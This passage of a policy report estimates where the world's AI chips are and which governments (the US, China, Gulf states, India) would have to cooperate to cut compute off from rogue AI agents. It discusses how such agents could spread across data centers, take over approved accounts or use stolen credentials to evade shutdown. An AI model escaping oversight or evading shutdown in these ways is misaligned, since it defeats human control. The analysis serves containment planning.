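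Neither registry is enough to establish how many independent governments would be needed to deny compute to a rogue AI. The CNAS registry can identify countries where a government has committed resources, but a commitment may be years away from a working data center. Richardson and colleagues' registry can show where Washington may be able to act through an American company, but an unidentified operator may be domestic or foreign. For a site in India, for example, the operator's nationality could determine whether an order from Washington is enough or the Indian government has to agree.

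CNAS argues that governments that build national data centers to avoid American clouds only move their dependence to another layer of American technology. A government that moves from an American cloud to its own cluster of Nvidia GPUs does still depend on the United States, but a supplier's control over chips works too slowly to stop agents that are already running. Cutting off those agents' compute quickly would now require that government's consent.

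## Estimates of chips and power by country

Neither the cloud catalogs nor the registries give the number of chips in each country, so researchers estimate it. The most widely used estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the growth of AI. Epoch bases them on trade and production records, studies of large data centers, and lists of clusters, which are groups of linked accelerators at one site.

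These estimates put the United States far ahead and China second. They are much less precise for lower-ranked countries, which would include most of the governments now buying accelerators for the first time.

### The world total

A country's share is hard to interpret without a world total, and the best evidence for that total comes from the companies that sell the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates sales of each chip model from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, using earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' work and news coverage. In January 2026 its total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 17.1 million. The three totals probably cover sales up to different dates,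 which makes a large difference because Epoch estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025.

Some of these chips were not yet installed. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. These lower totals are the relevant ones for an emergency on a given day.

The estimates are also more certain for some chips than for others. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a 5th to 95th percentile range for most chip models. It estimates that Nvidia sold about 791,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024, with a range of 676,000 to 930,000. For Huawei's Ascend 910C in the same quarter, it estimates 12,500, with a range from half to double that number. Epoch warns readers not to take the Huawei ranges too literally, because it has no revenue model to support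 them. The number of chips in China is therefore harder to estimate than the number in countries that buy mainly from Nvidia.

Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents might be able to run quite different numbers of agents. Epoch bases H100-equivalents on a chip's peak speed, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that newer chips can outperform older ones at running finished models by much more than their peak speeds suggest.

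### Following the chips through customs

Epoch's newest country estimates come from its database of AI chip imports, last updated on November 12, 2026. The database combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that the method relies on the fact that nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns finished silicon into a usable part. Most chips therefore must cross a border before they reach a data center.

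According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. The American lead is growing, since the United States received 78% of the new computing power in the first half of 2026.

China's share is larger when measured by number of chips than by computing power, because export controls have left it with weaker chips. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips. Weaker chips could still run rogue agents.

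Customs records also have problems. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that most international trade data use six-digit product codes, which mix AI hardware with other goods, and that including the code for personal laptops could overstate the AI trade. More detailed codes help, but they don't show where a machine will eventually run. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to sort the ten-digit American codes and found that Mexico is a key market for both imports and exports. Much of that trade is probably parts going to Mexico and finished servers coming back, so counting every shipment into Mexico as Mexican capacity would greatly overstate the number of accelerators there.

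Smuggling is harder to correct for. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An analyst relying on the Malaysian records would count about $3 billion of servers in Malaysia that should be counted in China.

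Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's computing power. This implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, which is 10% of the 20 million sold worldwide and is consistent with the imports database. If China's other chips are held fixed at about 1.3 million, the smuggling range would put China's share between 8% and 15% of the world total. The smuggled chips must also be subtracted from some other country's total. A few hundred thousand would hardly change the American share, but they could be a large part of the recorded total of a smaller host such as Malaysia.

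Customs data show where chips are but not who owns them. Epoch AI separately estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share is nearly the same as the 72% located in the United States, but it covers a different set of chips, because the five companies have data centers abroad and other companies own many of the chips on American soil. The US government could try to reach about 71% of the total through these five companies, wherever their machines are. Epoch AI cautions that the ownership data do not identify the chips' users, because most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use.

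### Measuring the largest sites

Researchers can also study the biggest AI data centers one at a time. Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, which give a rough idea of how much power a site can draw. If researchers know which chips the site uses, they can convert that power into H100-equivalents. OpenAI disclosed that the data centers it rented had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which was close to an estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending.

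Power is a poor measure of computing capacity when countries use different chips. Chinese accelerators need more electricity for the same work, so megawatts overstate the capacity of a Chinese site. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China's current share at 11.5% in gigawatts and only about 5% in H100-equivalents, using Epoch's data on chip owners. The 5% is half the share in the imports database. Smuggled chips may explain part of the gap, because without them the database's figure would fall to between 6% and 7% of the world total.

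*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reports that Epoch's directory of large sites had more than 60 entries in July 2026. Together these sites have about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed computing power. Only three of the top 60 are in China. One of China's largest, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

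The 27% is uncertain, partly because the directory includes sites under construction, so some of the 12 million may not exist yet. The percentage also implies a world total of about 44 million, but a stock of 20 million that kept tripling every year would have reached only about 35 million by July. With either total, most of the world's accelerators are outside these 60 or so sites, so a directory of giant data centers is little help in finding a few rogue agents.

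### The older figures of 75% and 15%

The often-quoted shares of AI computing power, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled a list of AI clusters from public reports and added up their computing power by country. It found that Britain, Germany and Japan, traditionally strong in supercomputing, now play only marginal roles.

Such a list depends on what owners choose to announce. American companies have often publicized their clusters to impress investors and customers, while Chinese owners have reasons to keep quiet about chips they may have acquired in violation of export controls. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same Epoch data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Small clusters are easy to miss in any country. The study itself notes that a cluster's location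 does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many of the systems are available through the cloud.

The two sets of figures come from different methods, so they don't show that China's share fell from 15% to 10% in a year. The older study added up known clusters, while the imports database is meant to count every chip that has arrived since 2022. The rise in the American share to 78% of new deliveries is better evidence of a trend because it comes from a single method.

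### The countries after China

China has far more AI computing power than any country ranked below it. Europe 2031 estimates that Europe as a whole has about 5% of the world's total, down from the 6% or 7% that analysts reported for early 2025. Most of Europe's computing power is in the Nordic countries. All countries other than the United States and China together have 18% of the world's total. If Europe has 5%, then the Gulf states, India, Japan, South Korea, Southeast Asia, Canada and everyone else share about 13%.

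That 13% is what remains after subtracting three other estimates, so any error in them changes it. If the true American share were 75% instead of 72%, the remainder would drop from 13% to 10%, a loss of nearly a quarter. The ranking of countries within it can also change quickly. Colossus 1, an American data center, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5% of the world total of 20 million at the end of 2025. One site of that size might have moved a country up several places.

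The case for enlisting the United States and China first in a coordinated denial of compute is therefore fairly secure, but the choice of a third government depends on data that could be out of date within months.

### A ranking that counted clusters nobody had built

In 2025 the company TRG Datacenters published *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking of countries that many others repeated. It puts the United States first with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million, and Saudi Arabia third with 7.2 million. China is seventh with 400,000.

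These numbers cannot describe chips that existed in 2025. The Emirati figure alone is larger than Stanford's total of 17.1 million for the whole world. The figures for the ten ranked countries add up to about 79 million, roughly four times Epoch's estimate of all accelerators sold by the end of 2025.

TRG does not say whether it left out planned clusters, but there is strong evidence that it counted them as if they were running. It used Epoch's list of clusters, and the Federal Reserve used the same data to chart planned expansion through 2030. TRG's figures for chips and computing power also conflict. For the Emirates, they imply that each of about 188,000 chips is as powerful as 123 H100s, while AMD's MI300X is equivalent to about 1.3 H100s in Epoch's sales data. For Saudi Arabia, they imply 133 H100-equivalents per chip. A likely explanation is that Epoch's list includes the planned computing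 power of future sites but often not their number of chips.

The power figures support the same conclusion. TRG lists 6.4 gigawatts for the Emirates, and one announced 5-gigawatt project could account for most of that. (The section on the Gulf programs covers how much of it is running.) With 23.1 million H100-equivalents, the Emirates would have about 3.6 million per gigawatt. OpenAI's data centers had about 0.9 million per gigawatt at the end of 2025, so the Emirati figure is plausible only if the sites will use much more efficient chips than those in service at that time.

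The error inflated some countries' totals far more than others. The Gulf states ranked at the top because they had announced enormous projects. China publishes little about its plans, so the Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of future clusters. TRG therefore compared the Emirates' announced projects with a partial list of China's existing machines.

This ranking would mislead an official deciding which governments to call in an emergency. China is the second-largest host, with about 10% of the world's computing power and nearly a fifth of its chips in Epoch's imports database, but it has only about half of 1% of the ranking's total. The United States, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and South Korea have about 95%, so their cooperation would seem to be nearly enough. An official who relied on the ranking would spend the first hours winning over Abu Dhabi and Riyadh for data centers that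 were mostly not yet built, and would leave China off the list.

### A forecast for 2031

Planned sites do matter for a question about the future, as long as the forecast labels them as planned. Europe 2031 expects countries outside the United States, China and Europe to hold about 11% of the world's AI computing power by the end of the decade. It lists these announcements of sites of at least one gigawatt:

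| Country | Announced sites (gigawatts) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | 5 |
| India | 3, 1 and 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 and 1 | 4 |
| Canada | 2.4 and 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.5, 1 and 1 | 3.5 |
| Brazil | 1.5 and 1 | 2.5 |

The total is almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 gigawatts forecast for all of Europe by 2031. There are also reported plans for sites of several hundred megawatts in countries such as Australia, Malaysia and Japan.

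The 11% depends heavily on the world total. The forecast starts from a projection by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and reduces it because of expected shortages in chip manufacturing. World capacity grows from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031, with annual growth slowing from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. As a check, the authors estimate that chipmakers will have about 700 extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. If half of the machines' capacity went to AI chips, chipmakers could produce enough for 390 to 430 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031.

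Eleven percent of 370 gigawatts is about 41 gigawatts, and the listed announcements cover a little more than half of that. Smaller sites, or large ones that nobody has announced yet, would have to supply the other 17 gigawatts, so the 11% is partly an assumption about future announcements. It could easily be too high if the biggest projects stall, and according to the paper, projects of several gigawatts are riskier in these countries than in the United States or Europe.

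The projection for Europe is based on a database of existing and announced sites of at least 10 megawatts, and on the assumption that companies will finish most of them. Europe's share would rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall back to slightly above 5% in 2031. France would have 37% of the European total, or about 2% of the world's. China would reach about 15%, measured in gigawatts, and the United States would keep a bit less than 70%. In a second scenario, an ambitious European policy raises Europe's share to 15% in 2031, mostly at the expense of the United States, which loses about nine percentage points.

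In the default scenario, countries outside the United States and China would together have about 16% of the total in 2031, measured in gigawatts. According to Epoch's imports database, the same countries received about 18% of the computing power delivered since 2022. This is weak evidence of a decline, because measuring in gigawatts makes China's share look larger and everyone else's smaller. But it gives no reason to expect sovereign AI programs to greatly increase these countries' combined share.

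### A smaller share of many more chips

A country's share of the world's AI chips can fall even while its number of chips grows quickly, if the world total grows faster. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

As a rough example, suppose the world's stock grew from 20 million to 35 million H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026, in line with the previous year's pace. Countries other than the United States received 22% of the new computing power, or about 3.3 million. If they held 28% of the total after those deliveries, as the imports database suggests, their stock grew by half, from about 6.5 million to 9.8 million, even as their share fell from about 32% to 28%.

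The effect is larger over the forecast period. If countries outside the United States, China and Europe have 11% of AI capacity in 2031, they will have about 41 gigawatts, more than the whole world had at the start of 2026.

Rogue agents need a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world total that is. Denying them 90% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would have left 2 million uncovered. At that time, OpenAI used about 1.7 million for all of its research, training and customer service. If the world total triples again, the uncovered 10% will triple too, even if no new country starts hosting accelerators.

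## The record of the Gulf programs

The United Arab Emirates probably came second in TRG's ranking because of one announced project, a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The first 200 megawatts were due by the end of September 2026, but in late October the company building them still described them as yet to come. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, has some chips running and plans for far more.

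Gulf governments or people close to them control much of the computing capacity being built there, while American companies supply the chips, rent part of the capacity and often operate it. Whether a site increases the number of governments that must agree to deny compute to a rogue AI therefore depends on the details of that site.

### The companies behind the Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the campus on May 15, 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build it on ten square miles and operate it with several American companies. The two governments reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers and promised stricter checks on who uses it.

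Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, although it is formally a private company. In return for American chips, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

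Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster inside the campus, and the only part with a published timetable. Its partners have different jobs:

- Khazna Data Centres, which belongs to G42, is developing the site, according to Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*.
- OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).
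- Nvidia was originally going to supply its GB300 systems, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*.
- G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them, in the judgment of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*.

Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners. The Emirates could order Khazna to cut the power, and Washington could order OpenAI or Oracle to stop the work. Either order might be enough, so Stargate UAE would not necessarily add a government to the coalition. But the contracts are private. If the two governments disagreed, G42 might be able to keep its own chips running without the American operators, perhaps after some delay.

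Who will use the other 4 gigawatts is less certain. In September 2025 G42 was negotiating with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI but had no agreements, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). G42 also wanted chips from AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. All three are American, so buying from them would reduce G42's dependence on Nvidia but not on the US government.

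### The first 200 megawatts

In May 2025, OpenAI promised 200 megawatts in 2026 in *Introducing Stargate UAE*. That December, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi wealth fund invested in G42, said the first phase would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. By June 2026, the target was "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

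On November 18, 2026, Epoch AI listed the cluster's current capacity as zero. It projected that the first two buildings would open in December with 200 megawatts and about 253,000 H100-equivalents. The projection relies on a satellite image from November 2025, when both buildings were partly complete. Epoch compared them with a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman, which was running more than a year late. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman one, but construction was moving faster. The image predates the war with Iran, so further delay would not be surprising.

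Epoch expects the full gigawatt by January 2028, with about 2 million H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $37.9 billion. Its more optimistic date is the third quarter of 2027, which would require that work on eight more buildings began in parallel in December 2025.

Two million H100-equivalents is more than OpenAI used for all its work at the end of 2025, but it may be a small share of the world total. If the world's stock kept tripling each year, it would reach about 180 million by the end of 2027, and Stargate UAE would have about 1% of it. A coalition could then cover 90% of the world's accelerators without the cluster, but it would need to include the cluster to stop every copy of a rogue agent.

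Even if the whole 5-gigawatt campus had chips as efficient as those Epoch expects in 2028, it would hold about 10 million H100-equivalents, less than half of TRG's figure for the Emirates.

### American export approvals

The United States must approve exports of advanced chips to the Gulf, and its terms were generous from the start. The May 2025 agreement reportedly allowed the Emirates up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, according to Middle East AI News. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that G42 stood to receive far more computing power than the Biden administration's rules would have permitted.

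The permits came more slowly than the announcements. An early batch of licenses covered several billion dollars of Nvidia chips for the Emirates. The Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain on November 19, 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s.

If each GB300 counts as one GPU with about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100, 35,000 of them are equivalent to nearly 90,000 H100s. Epoch expects about three times that many H100-equivalents in Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, so the cluster needed other approvals too.

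By mid-2026 the war and stalled chip exports had put the Emirati plan in trouble, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). The United States eased the exports with a rule that took effect on July 10. The rule keeps the license requirement for AI chips going to the Emirates but exempts a list of approved recipients (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Leber and colleagues think it is unclear what the United States got in return.

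| Recipient | Approval | Quantity | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | Not public |
| Humain | November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | Not public |
| Emirati government agencies | July 2026 rule | No limit in the rule | None |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | July 2026 rule | No limit in the rule | April 6, 2027 |
| Eight American companies and their subsidiaries | July 2026 rule | No limit in the rule | None |

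The eight companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies can apply for approval, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

The exemption for government agencies could matter most for denying compute to a rogue AI. An Emirati ministry can now import accelerators without a license and run them itself. The US government would then have no American operator to ask to shut them down and no expiring permit it could refuse to renew, though it could still change the rule. The exemption does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors, so a ministry could not simply pass its chips to one of them.

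G42 is in a weaker position. It and Core42 will have to reapply to keep their approved status unless they "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, which cites Bloomberg. The United States is already the main supplier of G42's data centers, and such a sale would also make it their home government. The Gulf's most prominent sovereign AI company would then not add to the number of governments needed to deny compute to rogue AI.

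### Stopping deliveries and stopping machines

The published terms would not let the US government switch off a machine that is already running. The July rule covers exports to the Emirates, shipments there from third countries, and transfers between parties inside the country. If G42's approval lapses in April 2027, it will need new permission to get more chips, but its installed chips will keep working.

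The controls also cover some related software and technology, so the United States could withhold certain updates, but that would be too slow to stop agents already running.

The terms of the November 2025 approvals are mostly secret. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* refers to "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promises continuous monitoring, but gives no details. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argued that the government should publish them. An unpublished condition could conceivably require G42 or Humain to suspend a customer's access at the U.S. government's request.

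In February 2026 G42 built monitoring to American specifications into its data centers, according to The Next Web. If the system records who is using the chips, it could help investigators find rogue agents and prove to Abu Dhabi that they are there. Someone who controls the account or the power supply would still have to shut them down.

Threatening to stop chip deliveries might work faster than stopping them. G42 needs hundreds of thousands more chips to finish the campus, and refusing to cooperate even briefly would not be worth losing them. This gives the US government considerable influence, but G42 and the Emirati government would still make the decision.

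### Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud

The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, the Oracle-operated system in CNAS's index, was already running while Stargate UAE was under construction nearby. It is the smaller of the two, with 4,000 or more Nvidia Blackwell GPUs in an Oracle cloud region, and its customer is the government of Abu Dhabi.

It is unclear how large this system is relative to the rest of the country's stock of chips. Al Mubarak said in December 2025 that the Emirates had a "couple of thousand" chips, which is fewer than this system alone contains. He may have meant only G42's chips, since the remark came in a discussion of G42's new export license.

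Four thousand Blackwell GPUs are equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s, a negligible share of the world total, but they could still run many rogue agents. If each copy of a large model needed eight GPUs, the system could run about 500 copies, and each copy could serve several agents at once.

The US government could go straight to Oracle, but it would probably want to ask Abu Dhabi's government first. Rogue agents on this system would most likely be using a government department's account, perhaps with stolen credentials, and Oracle might not know which programs the department had meant to run. Closing the whole account could interrupt public services. Abu Dhabi's officials could help Oracle stop the agents and leave the department's own programs running.

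The July 2026 rule gives Emirati agencies and Oracle permanent exemptions, so Abu Dhabi can expand this arrangement before G42's status is settled. It could also build its next system without Oracle.

### Humain, Qatar and Kuwait

Humain belongs to the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Humain's executives plan more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and want to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

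One Humain system was serving customers by September 2026. It uses AMD's MI355X accelerators, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). AMD, Cisco and Humain did not attach a size to it when they announced it, so its share of the Saudi total is unknown. The other projects were at earlier stages:

| Project | Capacity | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
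| AMD system | Not given | Serving customers |
| Expansion with AMD and Cisco | Up to 250 megawatts | Planned from 2027 |
| Expansion with Nvidia | Up to 84 megawatts | First deployments planned for the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast | First 100 of 1,500 megawatts | Construction begun |
| Al-Saad, in Riyadh | 100 megawatts, with an option for 200 | Seeking a contractor |

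MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that Humain is building the Oxagon site with the Saudi developer DataVolt. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) values the Riyadh contract at about $1 billion. Some of the expansions may go into these buildings, so the projects in the table with a stated first phase add up to at most 534 megawatts, less than a tenth of the 6 gigawatts Humain wants.

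Humain's Nvidia expansion amounts to about 27,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts. If that customer manages its own machines, Washington could probably reach well over half of the expansion through the customer. If Humain manages them and the customer only rents time, the customer could stop its own work but could not remove other users.

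Humain, which the Saudi government controls, is the likely operator of the remaining capacity. The United States could delay Humain's next shipment of chips, especially since the July rule did not benefit Saudi Arabia, but it would need Riyadh's help to cut off a customer quickly. Humain is therefore a better candidate than Stargate UAE for adding a government to the coalition, though its only known operating capacity so far is a single AMD system.

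Amazon is also building a cloud region in Saudi Arabia. In *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, Combs (2026) expected it to open in 2026. Once it opens, an American company will be able to switch off some of the chips in the country remotely, but only a Saudi company will be able to do so for others.

Qatar and Kuwait are further behind. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company called Qai in December 2025, and Qai announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield. In March 2025, Microsoft announced plans to open a cloud region in Kuwait. Both announcements were for future sites. Washington could act directly through Microsoft at the Kuwaiti site, but the Qatari site might not have an American operator.

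### Damage and redesign after the 2026 war

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran. Iran responded with missile and drone attacks on Gulf states that host American forces. In March, its attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. In September, The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted.

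In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had already come under attack.

Emirati officials then began to change the plan. The first phase would continue at the same site with added protection, but the rest of the campus would probably be split into data centers across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power. They might also put the most sensitive systems, such as those with military data, inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it reviewed the details continuously. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final design.

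Spreading the campus over several sites would not add a host government, because all the sites would be in the Emirates. It might add local operators, and it would make checking a shutdown slower. The protective measures have a larger effect. Backup power would keep the machines running after someone cut the grid connection, and a bunker would be harder for a foreign government to disable by force. Both would make outsiders depend more on the cooperation of the people inside.

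The timing of an emergency would matter too. In March 2026 the Emirati government was defending its cities and bases against missiles. A request to trace suspicious activity in a data center would have gone to security officials already busy with that defense, including Sheikh Tahnoun, who is responsible for national security and controls G42.

### What the governments want

Gulf governments want income that does not depend on oil. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible Emirati export, and thinks the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people. A government with this aim would have little reason to protect one rogue customer but a strong reason to resist closing an entire data center, because paying customers would lose service and might not return. The war has made losing customers a greater concern. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat,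 told Reuters that Gulf states had long promoted themselves as safe havens and now had to reassure investors.

The Gulf states also want American protection. Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing* quotes Steven A. Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations, who calls AI "the mother of all insurance policies." They are betting that Washington will defend countries that American technology companies depend on. The bet had mixed results in the war. Iran attacked American data centers in the Gulf, but military ties between the United States and the Emirates grew closer.

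The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives Emirati support in the war as one reason for the July rule. That month the US and Emirati militaries set up a joint AI task force in Abu Dhabi, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. A government that relies on the United States for air defense and chips would find it hard to refuse an urgent American request. It could much more easily refuse the same request from Beijing, or from a group of countries without the United States.

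Domestic use, however, could make a shutdown harder. The Emirati government aims to use AI agents in half of its sectors, services and operations by April 2028. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, expects Stargate UAE to have enough capacity to connect every government agency to leading models. If the plan succeeds, a broad shutdown meant to stop rogue agents could also stop permits, payments or hospital systems. Officials would probably ask for exemptions for these services, and investigators would have to show that no rogue agents were hiding in the exempted systems.

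Abu Dhabi therefore seems likely to agree quickly to a narrow order that Washington supports and to bargain over a broad one. American influence over G42 may be greatest before April 6, 2027, while the company still needs a decision on its chip supply. A permanent approval would weaken that influence unless it came with American ownership.

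## The record in India, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia

In the Gulf, a few state-linked companies hold most of the locally controlled chips. India's chips are spread more widely, and its government subsidizes the rental of GPUs held by at least 14 companies. Japan and South Korea also each fund several companies, while Malaysia and Indonesia rely heavily on private and foreign-owned data centers.

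A subsidy program can add many operators while the number of governments that must cooperate stays the same. To stop a rogue AI agent that had spread across India's program, investigators might need more than a dozen companies to act, but the Indian government has authority over all of them.

### How the IndiaAI Mission works

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion, a little over $1 billion, over five years. Compute subsidies account for more than 40% of the budget, according to an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution cited in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026).

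The mission mostly pays for computing time instead of buying computers. Companies bid to offer GPUs through a cloud service, and the lowest bids set the prices. After three rounds, the average price was about ₹115 per GPU hour, or ₹140 for an Nvidia H100, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill, but Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* reports that companies building India's own large models pay nothing.

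Researchers, students, start-ups, small businesses and government bodies can apply. According to IndiaAI, the agency that runs the program, applicants log in with a government digital identity, and an official checks their documents. They then submit a project proposal. A committee reviews any request for more than 5,000 GPU hours, while smaller requests get automatic approval. Providers must restrict access to listed network addresses and conduct regular audits.

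A rogue agent would find it harder to pass these checks than to open an ordinary cloud account with a stolen credit card, but it could still take over an approved user's account. Even the 5,000 GPU-hours available without committee review are enough to run eight GPUs for 26 days.

The checks also give the government some control. Under the tender document quoted by NDTV, IndiaAI has the power to approve end users and engages each provider for 36 months. IndiaAI knows who its subsidized users are and which company serves them, so it could probably identify an account quickly and tell the provider to close it.

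That control may soon cover a smaller share of the chips. In October 2026 officials told Business Standard that too few Indian customers were using the GPUs, and that the government would let providers sell time on them at commercial rates to anyone in the world. The providers would hold the records on these commercial customers, and IndiaAI might have none.

Indian companies, however, report a shortage of GPUs. Start-ups wait three or four months for them, according to Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), and the payments company Juspay says it does not have enough. Both accounts could be true, because some companies want to own their GPUs or need newer models, and larger firms may not qualify for the subsidy.

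### How many of the GPUs are running

The Indian government's original target was 10,000 GPUs. Bidders offered 18,693 in the first round, and the second round brought the total to 34,333. A third round added about 3,850 chips, including 1,050 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, according to TelecomLive's *Third tender set to add 3,800 GPUs to IndiaAI GPU cluster*. That brought the total to about 38,180 chips.

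In March 2026 the government said the mission had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs (*IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem*, 2026). That total is so close to the sum of the offers that it probably includes every GPU companies have promised, whether or not it is running.

By June 2025 providers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 chips, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. Two of the first ten providers, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had installed none, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*. Providers have surely installed more since, so the number running in late 2026 was probably between 17,300 and 38,231.

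The next expansion is late. In February 2026 the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised 20,000 more GPUs "in the coming weeks", according to the government publication *India's AI Moment* (PIB, 2026). In August Sahdev still gave the total as just over 38,000, and in October officials described a new round for 10,000. *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender* reports that bidders had complained that costs were rising and contracts were too short to justify large investments. In the latest round the government will buy five years of GPU time in advance and give it to users as they apply.

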